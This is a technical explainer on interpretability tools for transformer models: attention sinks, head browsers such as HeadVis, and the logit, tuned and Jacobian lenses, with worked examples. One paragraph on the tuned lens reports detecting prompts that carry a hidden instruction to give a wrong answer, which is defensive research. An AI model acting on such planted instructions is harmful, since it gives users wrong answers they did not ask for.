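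Part of the reason is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute at some position still has to put its attention somewhere. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start marker. In their example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head adds very little when it attends to the marker and a lot when it attends to the apostrophe.

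The marker's key is short too, which would normally make for a low score. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) attributes the high score to the key's direction, which is almost the same as that of the queries. A dot product is the two vectors' lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. For a query of length 10, a key of length 2 with a cosine of 0.9 gives 18, while a key of length 10 with a cosine of 0.05 gives only 5.

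Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they stop information from different positions blending too much as it passes through many layers. When they replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model's vectors without the start marker than with it. But the missing sink may not explain all of the extra spread, because removing the marker may disturb a model in other ways. In small models that they had trained with a fixed start marker, leaving it out raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

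The input to BertViz should include the start marker if the model was trained with one, since otherwise the picture shows a model that isn't working properly. Hiding the lines to the first token is reasonable, but rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 is misleading. Suppose a head gives 0.95 to the first token, 0.04 to "nurse" and 0.01 to all the other tokens combined. After rescaling, "nurse" has a weight of 0.8, and a head that was almost idle appears to be strongly focused on it.

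Some newer models have far weaker sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, who gave each head a gate, a number computed from the input that scales the head's output up or down. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, but only to 30.1 per cent when all the heads shared one gate score. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that gates remove sinks only if they depend on the current context, and concludes that the sink itself works as a learned gate. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has gates of this kind. Its attention pictures should be easier to read, but they could mislead in a new way, because a head can attend strongly to a word while its gate is almost closed, and a viewer that draws only attention weights doesn't show the gate.

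### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since mostly moved from asking whether attention is an explanation to measuring when it predicts the effect of a change. BertViz's documentation now warns that attention weights don't necessarily explain predictions directly, and it refers users to other methods for finding out how the input affects the output.

Attention heads with striking patterns can be unimportant. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Voita and colleagues in which heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important when removed. Heads for rare words had lower average attention but proved essential for unusual inputs. Choosing heads by eye can therefore mislead, because the parallel lines produced by attention to neighbouring words are one of the first things a person notices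 in the model view.

Attention can also look the same when behaviour differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied models that were told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. At the moment of decision, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention of 0.011 when models used the word and 0.012 when they avoided it, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. Averaging over many heads could hide a difference in one or two, but a user looking for a general lapse of attention to the instruction wouldn't have found one.

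Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax in every head. This raised the average attention to these tokens by 16 to 24 per cent but had no measurable effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't control it. Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. In the Llama model, the 24 per cent increase was from only 0.0112 to 0.0139, and they checked it only for tokens five positions away, although they measured predictions at distances of 40 to 90. The experiment also provides little evidence about individual heads with specific functions, because it applied the same change to every head.

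*ICE* (2026) tested explanations by changing the words they mark as important and scored them by a win rate, where 50 per cent is chance. The results for attention depended heavily on the model and the dataset. GPT-2 scored 44.0 per cent on IMDb and 70.8 per cent on AG News, while a Llama 3.2 model scored 86.4 per cent on a set of sentence pairs. Explanations based on gradients were often worse. In 18 of 56 English tests that deleted words, the explanation did worse than chance, and most of these involved gradients. Jain and Wallace had compared attention with gradients, so their low correlations may partly reflect faults in the gradient-based explanations, although their results for removing words don't have that problem. *ICE* also found no correlation between how well an explanation matched human judgement and how faithful it was, so a BertViz picture is no more likely to be right because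 it makes sense.

Attention weights are more useful when calibrated against interventions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents AT2, which removes parts of the input, records how the output changes, and learns how much to count each head's attention when predicting those changes. If two heads give a sentence weights of 0.9 and 0.2, and AT2 has learned coefficients of 0 and 5 for them, the sentence scores 0 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.2 = 1, and the whole score comes from the head with the thinner line. AT2's attributions were about as good as those of methods that need much more computation. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that combining attention with gradients also tends to work better than using attention alone. A user who finds a promising line in BertViz still has to learn whether removing that head changes the output and what the head does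 in other texts. Browsers such as HeadVis help with the latter by collecting examples from many texts.

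## Finding out what an attention head does across many texts

A head that looks specialised on one sentence may do something else in ordinary text. Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small looked harmful in prompts where one of two named people gives something to the other. If John and Mary go to a shop and the text ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the head lowers the logit of the correct answer, "John". In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied the same head on web text similar to GPT-2's training data and found that it usually helps. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word is already in the text. The head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the John and Mary prompt, the repeated word is the correct answer, so lowering its logit makes the prediction worse.

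To measure how much of the head's role copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything from the head's output except its suppression of words the model was about to repeat. The deletion changed the model's predictions 23.1 per cent as much as replacing the head's whole output with its average did, so copy suppression explained 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the output. That direct effect was most of the head's total effect.

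BertViz draws one text at a time, so its users would have to look at many pictures to reach a conclusion like this. Other tools collect the texts for them.

### Searching and plotting many texts

*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) adapts LSTMVis's search for similar states to transformers. The user enters a sentence and picks a token. The tool compares the token's vector with that of every token in an annotated corpus and lists the 50 with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Charts summarise the matches by part of speech and grammatical role.

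A user can also search by what the heads do. The tool scales each head's output to a length of 1, joins the outputs of a layer into one long vector, and sets the unselected heads to zero. It then ranks corpus words by their average similarity across the selected heads. With two heads selected, a word with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 (average 0.7) ranks above one with 0.6 for both.

Hoover and colleagues tried this on BERT by masking "escape" in a sentence about a girl who goes to a pub "to escape the din of her city". When they searched with all the heads in layer 5, the word that received the most attention was a direct object, like "din", in 18 of the 50 matches. No single head picked out direct objects, but heads 6 and 9 together did, along with words like "the". The corpus was one book, *The Wizard of Oz*, and they don't report how many direct objects a random set of 50 matches would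 contain. The user also still has to choose the sentence that starts the search.

For each head, *AttentionViz* plots the queries and keys from 200 sentences, about 10,000 points, so the user doesn't have to choose a sentence to start from. The plot is designed to place each query near the keys it attends to. In the raw vectors, queries and keys often form separate clouds, so the program makes two adjustments that leave the attention weights unchanged.

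The program first adds the same vector to every key. For a query of (2, 1), the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) have scores of 2 and 1. Adding (3, −1) to both keys gives (4, −1) and (3, 0), with scores of 7 and 6. The difference is still 1, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. It then multiplies all the queries by a number and divides all the keys by the same number, which leaves every dot product unchanged.

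After these adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2. A value of −1 would mean that the closer of two pairs always had the higher dot product. Reducing 64 dimensions to two or three distorts the distances further, and one expert who tried the tool asked how to know whether to trust the picture.

Some shapes were easy to interpret. A spiral in layer 3 of BERT belonged to a head that attends to the next word. Another shape, in a few later layers, appeared only on a dataset of paired sentences, where the heads attended to the start, middle and end of the text. A view of 200 sentences can therefore miss a behaviour that those sentences don't trigger. The plots also leave out value vectors, so they don't show what information a head passes on.

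### Induction heads and how to score them

The best-known type of attention head is the induction head, which helps a model repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. If B followed A earlier and A appears again, the head attends from the second A to B and raises the logit of B. In "Aunt Sally smiled. Aunt", it attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally".

This behaviour is simple enough to score automatically. A program finds every place where a token repeats and averages the head's attention from the repeat to the token that followed the earlier copy. Attention weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 at three such places give a score of 0.6. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls this average the prefix matching score and plots it for models of many sizes. Induction heads formed in the last layer of small models without feed-forward blocks, but mostly in the first half of models with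 24 or 40 layers.

The usual test text is a repeated random sequence of tokens. Because the sequence has no grammar or meaning, a high score can reflect little besides the repetition. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), about 3 per cent of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more on such sequences, and some scored up to 0.98.

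### The HeadVis workflow

HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, combines scores like this with examples from a large dataset. In *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), its developers use it on heads from the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. An investigation typically goes through these steps:

1. The user picks a head from a scatter plot whose axes can show the layer, the induction score or another measure. The induction score is the prefix matching score computed on ordinary text. Heads at the extremes are often the easiest to interpret.
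2. The user browses texts from the dataset, grouped by the head's largest attention weight in each. Colour shows the largest weight that each token gives, and pointing at a token shows where it attends.
3. The tool takes the pairs of tokens for which the head produces its longest output vectors. It plots their queries, keys and outputs with PCA. Separate clusters suggest that the head has separate behaviours.
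4. For a puzzling pair, the tool splits the attention score into contributions from pairs of learned features.
5. The user writes new sentences to test the resulting guess.

The groups in the second step matter because a head's strongest examples may not be typical. The public version, described in Anthropic's code repository *headvis*, has ten groups, ordered from strongest to weakest. It ignores attention to the first token when computing the largest weight, because that attention would otherwise dominate the ranking in most models.

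### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

BertViz's neuron view splits a score by the coordinates of the query and key, which rarely mean anything. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split it by features instead. This is possible because a score, before softmax, is a product of two vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair:

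$$q \cdot k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (W_Q f_i)\cdot(W_K g_j) + \text{other terms}$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is a feature at the position that gathers information and *a<sub>i</sub>* is its activation, while *g<sub>j</sub>* is a feature at the position it may gather from and *b<sub>j</sub>* is that feature's activation. *W<sub>Q</sub>* and *W<sub>K</sub>* are the head's query and key matrices. The other terms come from constants and from what the features don't capture.

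One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". With invented numbers, the score from the last "Mary" to "Sue" might split like this:

| Feature at "Mary" (activation) | Feature at "Sue" (activation) | Product through the head's matrices | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | Token after "Mary" (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
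| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Token after "Mary" (3) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "Mary" (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The total is 4.9. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in the real scores, where two pairs contributed strongly and the mixed pairs contributed only weakly. The heads were matching the word itself and, independently, the kind of name.

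They also tested whether such features affect the model's answer. In a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, they removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" from the key calculation in selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when a few stop attending. The result therefore doesn't show that any one head is essential.

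A split score doesn't fully explain an attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores at other positions. If "Sue" has a score of 4.9 and the only other position has a score of 2.9, "Sue" gets a weight of 0.88. If the other score is 6.9, the weight is 0.12, even though the feature pairs at "Sue" are the same. A user can also inspect the pairs at the competing position, but the method doesn't automatically find the ones that matter.

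### A head that matches rhymes

One of the induction heads that Luger and colleagues found doesn't need an exact repetition. In a poem, it attended strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before. The feature pairs showed that this happened because a feature at "gleam" for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacted with a feature at the line break for "newline after an 'ee' sound". Like an ordinary induction head, the head then raised the logit of the token it attended to, in this case another line break.

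Luger and colleagues found other heads, mostly in the middle layers, that match opposites, words across languages, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. The induction score counts only exact repetitions, so matching "gleam" with "dream" doesn't raise it. A head with a low score may therefore still do this looser matching.

### One head with three behaviours

Anthropic researchers previously studied an early head that helps the model track the length of a line of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one. Viewing the head in HeadVis revealed two more behaviours. The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also links the pieces of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

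Together the three behaviours covered most of the examples Luger and colleagues examined. Under PCA, the behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. This supports the idea that they are distinct within the model as well as to a human reader, but PCA shows only the directions of greatest variation, which may have little effect on the attention score. A stronger test, which nobody had done for this head, would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and check whether together they reproduce the original.

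The description of the year behaviour was also incomplete. The examples and the feature pairs both suggested that it applied to every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested successive years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. They don't explain the cut-off. A user would find it hard to notice while browsing, because they would have to see that examples from the last few years of the range were missing.

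A head can combine unrelated behaviours more easily than a feed-forward neuron. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled up or down, so its output alone doesn't distinguish between its meanings for later layers. A head's output can point in many directions (64 independent ones in GPT-2 small), so the head can use different directions for different behaviours.

### A head without a clear description

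Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls a head an "answer selection head" if it finds the correct option in multiple-choice questions, even if it does other things too. When Luger and colleagues examined one in HeadVis, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. Such questions are rare in ordinary text, so their absence is weak evidence about how the head treats them, but it shows that the name describes only part of what the head does.

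PCA didn't help, because the points formed a single cloud, but the feature pairs were more informative. In a multiple-choice question, a feature for being about to answer interacted with one for "correct answer". Different features had similar roles in a text that classified sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers. In all three cases, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it.

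This could be one general behaviour or many that follow the same template. Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that gave a similar result. They found several that also mark relevant content. These features are almost at right angles in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together, which suggests that the head treats them alike.

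Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one behaviour, but they aren't convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and the description "relevant content" is so loose that almost any example could fit it. With a precise description, they or another model could search the dataset for exceptions.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

The strongest examples for another head, in the middle layers, were full of places, people and teams, but the head did not simply match people with the teams they are known for. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. Luger and colleagues wrote sentences to test the head further, and found that from "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

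They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and stated that all were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. Choosing a city at random would pick the foreign one 20 per cent of the time.

To see how this works, Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city from separate short phrases, and subtracted the averages. The cosine between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, while for foreign cities it averaged +0.01. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a cosine of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign of the similarity. The head therefore lowers the scores of the country's own cities rather than searching for foreign ones, and softmax shifts the weight to what is left. If four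 cities have a score of −2 and the foreign one has 0, the foreign city gets a weight of 0.65 and each of the others 0.09. An attention picture would show a thick line to the foreign city but not the suppression that produced it.

The head's behaviour was much less clear on ordinary text. In one example, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The feature pairs included an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned a Zambian charity, Chikumbuso. HeadVis can rank all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, and this ranking revealed an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes Zambia features at "a". The word at a position can therefore be a poor guide to the information stored there.

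When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. Across 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. Most of the fall from 0.87 also occurs with these other countries, so 0.08 should be compared with 0.27. The suppression is still visible, but something else about "Ivory Coast" must account for the unusually high starting value.

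Many of the head's other examples didn't fit the pattern, and Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what it does. They tested this head by changing the input and measuring the head's attention. They didn't remove the head, so the results don't show how much it affects the model's next word.

### When a head is the wrong unit

HeadVis explains one pair of tokens at a time, so it could easily miss a rule such as "attend to A if there is one, otherwise to B", which depends on competition between positions. Luger and colleagues also point out that researchers have rarely studied heads that attend over long distances, although these may determine how a chatbot uses instructions from the start of a conversation.

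Some behaviours may be spread across several heads, making them hard to interpret in any single head and clear only when those heads are viewed together. Luger and colleagues suspect this but had no confirmed example from a real language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from a small model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The paper splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces, trained so that only a few are needed for any input. The pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads, even for a behaviour as simple as attending to the previous token. A head browser would show each head's share of such a behaviour on a separate page.

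The opposite problem, where one head has several behaviours, may be easier to handle. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) splits a head's query, key and value matrices into separate directions and proposes labelling each direction automatically, so that a head can have several descriptions. Luger and colleagues also raise the problem that a single behaviour may involve too many directions for a short description, which neither approach solves. The answer selection head could be an example.

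### Using HeadVis on open models

Neuronpedia added HeadVis in June 2026. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, report that it covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. A finder lists the top heads by induction score, attention to the previous token, attention to the token itself, or entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. One head found this way, in a small Qwen model, follows repetitions of a species name, "Glenea anticepunctata". All the examples come from one public text collection, a version of the Pile, so behaviours that are rare in it are unlikely to appear.

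Researchers can also run HeadVis on their own models, but they must first complete the programs that collect the data and answer live requests. The repository provides a working display and only outlines of these programs. Anthropic suggests using its coding tool, Claude Code, to complete them. It doesn't maintain the repository. Splitting scores into feature pairs also requires a trained set of features for the model.

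The open-source release doesn't let users type in a sentence to see a head's attention or rank all heads on a chosen pair of tokens, both of which were important in the cases above. The server outline specifies how to add typed sentences, but users have to write the code. Without it, they can browse examples and form a guess, but they need another program to run a test like the one that revealed the 1986 cut-off. For an open model, a short script that prints one head's attention for a series of prompts is enough.

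### Models with few attention layers

Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.6-27B* lists HeadVis pages only for every fourth layer from 3 to 63, with 24 heads in each. As with Qwen3.5-9B, this is because the other layers are recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers, which have no attention weights to draw, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B*, a copy of the model card. HeadVis covers all 384 of the model's ordinary attention heads, but these are in only 16 of its 64 layers.

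Lin and Chanin count 192 heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B by multiplying 24 layers by 8 heads per layer. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-0.8B* lists only six layers, which makes 48 heads. It is unclear whether the total of 36,000 includes heads that don't exist.

In such a model, failing to find a head for some behaviour is weak evidence that the model lacks the behaviour, because a recurrent layer may produce it. Tracing where a head's information comes from is also harder. In Claude Haiku 3.5, ranking the heads on "a" and "chikumbuso" led to the head that had written the Zambia features. If a DeltaNet layer had written them, no head in the ranking would have been responsible, and the user might have picked one that happened to attend between the same two words. The attention layers in Qwen3.6-27B also have gates, so thick lines need the same caution as in Qwen3-Next.

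## Reading a model's intermediate states as words

In one of the HeadVis cases, the vector at the unrelated word "a" held information about Zambia. A direct way to read such a vector is to decode it with the model's own output layer, as if the model had stopped at that point. The pseudonymous author nostalgebraist named this method the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020).

### The logit lens, worked through

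The lens normalises an intermediate vector *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>, multiplies it by the output matrix *W<sub>U</sub>* and applies softmax:

$$p_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Take a model with three layers, vectors of two coordinates and a vocabulary of three words. Its output matrix scores "the" as 3 times the first coordinate, "Rome" as 3 times the second, and "Paris" as 2 times their sum. Normalising means dividing by the root mean square, which for (7, 1) is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5. After "The capital of Italy is", the lens might give:

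| Layer | Vector | Normalised | Logits (the, Paris, Rome) | Probabilities | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 4.2, 3.2, 0.6 | 0.72, 0.26, 0.02 | the |
| 2 | (6, 6) | (1, 1) | 3, 4, 3 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | Paris |
| 3 | (2, 14) | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.6, 3.2, 4.2 | 0.02, 0.26, 0.72 | Rome |

The last row is the model's real output. The other two are what it would have produced if the remaining layers had added nothing.

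The usual display is a grid with a column for each position in the text and a row for each layer. Each cell contains the top token, and in the original version the cell's colour shows that token's logit. nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the text. After "an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" before it changed to the correct "oregressive" in later layers. Early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right kind, and the final answer often appeared long before the last layer. However, when a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top token only in the last few layers.

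A grid of top tokens hides the runners-up. In the example, "Paris" always ranks first or second but appears in only one row. Colouring each cell by the rank of the model's final answer, as nostalgebraist also did, shows whether that answer was already near the top.

### Why early layers decode badly

The lens reads a layer correctly only if that layer stores words in the directions the output matrix uses. Transformers tend to keep the same directions from layer to layer because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, but this is not guaranteed. If the small model stored "Rome" as (14, 2) in layer 1 and swapped the coordinates later, the lens would display "the" for layer 1.

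In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens fails on several open models. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the word the model had just read. The lens was also systematically biased towards some tokens. To measure this bias, the researchers averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the lens's averages with those of the final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the difference was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

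One cause is that later layers may add roughly the same vector whatever the text, and the logit lens leaves this vector out. Another is that the directions themselves drift with depth. The tuned lens corrects for both by training a "translator" for each layer, made up of a matrix *A*<sub>ℓ</sub> and a constant vector *b*<sub>ℓ</sub>:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

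A matrix can undo the swapped coordinates, and the constant *b* can supply the missing vector. Suppose the small model's later layers add (−5, 13) to the layer 1 vector on average. If *b* = (−5, 13) and the matrix changes nothing, (7, 1) becomes (2, 14), and the lens already displays "Rome" at layer 1.

Training adjusts the translators to bring the lens's predictions at each layer as close as possible to the model's final ones. Belrose and colleagues report that this takes under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. The tuned lens had lower prediction error than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. It was also much less biased. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on it, so a fine-tuned model may not need a new lens.

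The tuned lens can also help detect prompts with a hidden instruction to give a wrong answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, an outlier detector based on how the predictions changed from layer to layer scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance. But a method that used only the vector from one middle layer, without decoding it, matched or beat the tuned lens on eight of the nine tasks, so turning the vectors into words added little for detection alone.

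A remedy without training is to mix the model's input and output matrices. GPT-2 uses one table of token vectors for both purposes, while Llama and Mistral models have separate ones. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, a tool that also traces predictions back through the layers, found early layers easier to read with the input matrix and late ones with the output matrix. They therefore decode layer *l* of *L* with

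$$W^{(l)} = \left(1 - \frac{l}{L}\right) W_{\text{in}}^{\top} + \frac{l}{L}\, W_{\text{out}}$$

At layer 8 of 32, the input matrix makes up three quarters of the mixture. Brunello and colleagues prefer this method to a trained decoder, which they think adds complexity and possible errors, but they support their choice with examples rather than a measured comparison. The lower rows of such a grid tend to show the word the model has just read, which a user could mistake for an early prediction.

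### Whether a trained lens adds information

A translator might compute an answer that the model hasn't reached, or use patterns in the vector that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues reply that they train the lens to match the model's own output rather than the true next word, so training doesn't reward the lens for predicting the next word better than the model does.

They also tested the lens by intervention, searching for the directions in the vector whose removal most changed the lens's output and then removing the same directions inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens's output but little effect on the model's.

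This is good evidence that the lens reads information the model uses, but it doesn't show that the model has already turned that information into an answer at that layer. In the small example, displaying "Rome" at layer 1 correctly predicts the output but hides that the model favoured "Paris" at layer 2. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens displayed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model. In the first third of the layers, nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant *b*, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens is therefore good for finding how early the output becomes predictable, but poor for finding intermediate steps.

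### Switching neurons on and off in LM-Debugger

A lens can show that the favoured word changed between two layers, but not which neurons changed it. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *LM-Debugger*, decode the output weights of single feed-forward neurons as well. Leaving out constants, a feed-forward block's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

$$\mathrm{FeedForward}(h) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i$$

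Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is the neuron's activation and *v<sub>i</sub>* is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by *m<sub>i</sub>*. Multiplying *v<sub>i</sub>* by the output matrix gives the tokens that the neuron promotes. In the small model, a neuron with *v* = (−1, 2) scores "the" at −3, "Paris" at 2 and "Rome" at 6. An activation of 4 adds (−4, 8), which is the whole change from layer 2 to layer 3. Setting the activation to 0 leaves the residual stream at (6, 6), and the model outputs "Paris".

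For each layer, LM-Debugger lists the top tokens before and after the feed-forward block and the ten neurons that contribute most. Clicking on a neuron brings up the tokens it promotes. The user can switch a neuron off, which sets its activation to zero, or on, which gives it the same activation as the layer's dominant neuron. The user can also search for neurons by the words they promote, without giving the model any input text.

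For the prompt "This book is for", the top tokens in a 24-layer GPT-2 shifted towards words for people in later layers. They included "example" and "instance" at layer 4, "sale" and "anyone" at layer 15, and "anyone" and "beginners" at layer 20. The tool doesn't display attention heads, but a user can infer their effect by comparing the tokens after one block with those before the next, since any difference comes from attention.

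Geva and colleagues also changed the model's output. GPT-2 completed "My wife is working as a" with "nurse", "teacher" or "waitress". They searched for "software", "developer" and "engineer", found two suitable neurons and switched them on. The top words became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". Two neurons, 0.002 per cent of the total, can therefore redirect a prediction when their activations are set high, but the experiment doesn't show what produced "nurse". To find that out, a user would have to switch off neurons that were active in the original run. The tokens listed for a neuron also cover only its direct effect on the output, and later layers may respond to what it adds.

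### The Jacobian lens

A model can use a word in its reasoning without being about to output it. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find such words. It replaces all the layers after layer ℓ with one matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad p_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

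Each entry of *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> measures how much, on average, a tiny increase in one coordinate at position *t* changes one coordinate of the final vector at the same position or a later one, *t*′. If an increase of 0.01 raises the final coordinate by 0.02, 0 and 0.04 in three contexts, the ratios are 2, 0 and 4, and the entry is their average, 2. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. They compute the matrices once per model and reuse them for every prompt.

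If *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> changed nothing, the result would be the logit lens. The J-lens differs because it corrects for drifting directions and counts effects on later words as well as the next one. It also averages these effects across ordinary texts. A vector that represents a spider may lead to "8" in a question about legs, but it more often leads to the word "spider" later in a text, so the lens displays "spider".

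The tuned lens also applies a matrix at each layer, but the two methods give very different results. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request, explains that the tuned lens's regression captures whatever usually accompanies a concept by the final layer, while the other method's derivative measures the effect of slightly increasing the concept itself.

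*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) links the average derivative to the best linear fit and works out where they differ. For example, if *x* is a single number that is always −1 or 1 and the later layers compute *x*³, a line fitted to the results has a slope of 1, but the derivative, 3*x*², is 3 at both points.

### The spider test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", without writing the intermediate step. The J-lens displays "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses this intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues measured how far the vector pointed along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model's top answer changed to "6".

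On 50 such two-step prompts, the exchange produced the matching new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent on Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate words took effect earlier than exchanging the answers directly, by a median of about 17 per cent. If the exchange worked only because the "spider" direction contains some of "8", both should take effect at the same depth.

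Gurnee and colleagues also compared the three lenses on prompts with known intermediate steps:

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout on the Mars prompt | Fragments, then "Mars", "red" | "red" from early on | "color", "Mars", "red" |
| Finding intermediate steps | Second | Third | First |
| Predicting the next token | Second through most layers | First | Third through most layers |

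The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the six sets of prompts, including the two-step questions.

A word in the readout may play no part in the task. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the language the model named, but the continuation stayed in Spanish. The model may also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. When it continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how long the line was.

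### Using the J-lens, and its critics

Neuronpedia offers the J-lens in the browser, with ready-made lenses for 36 models, up to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On a version of the spider question, the lens ranked "spiders" first for a Qwen model. Users can also swap words, but it is easy to overdo this on small models, where selecting fewer layers works better. Anthropic's own viewer shows a table of the top words at each layer and position, and users can pin a word to follow its rank across layers and positions.

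Readouts from the first third of the layers are usually noise, and some later ones make no sense either. Each entry in a readout is a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the list doesn't show how its words are related.

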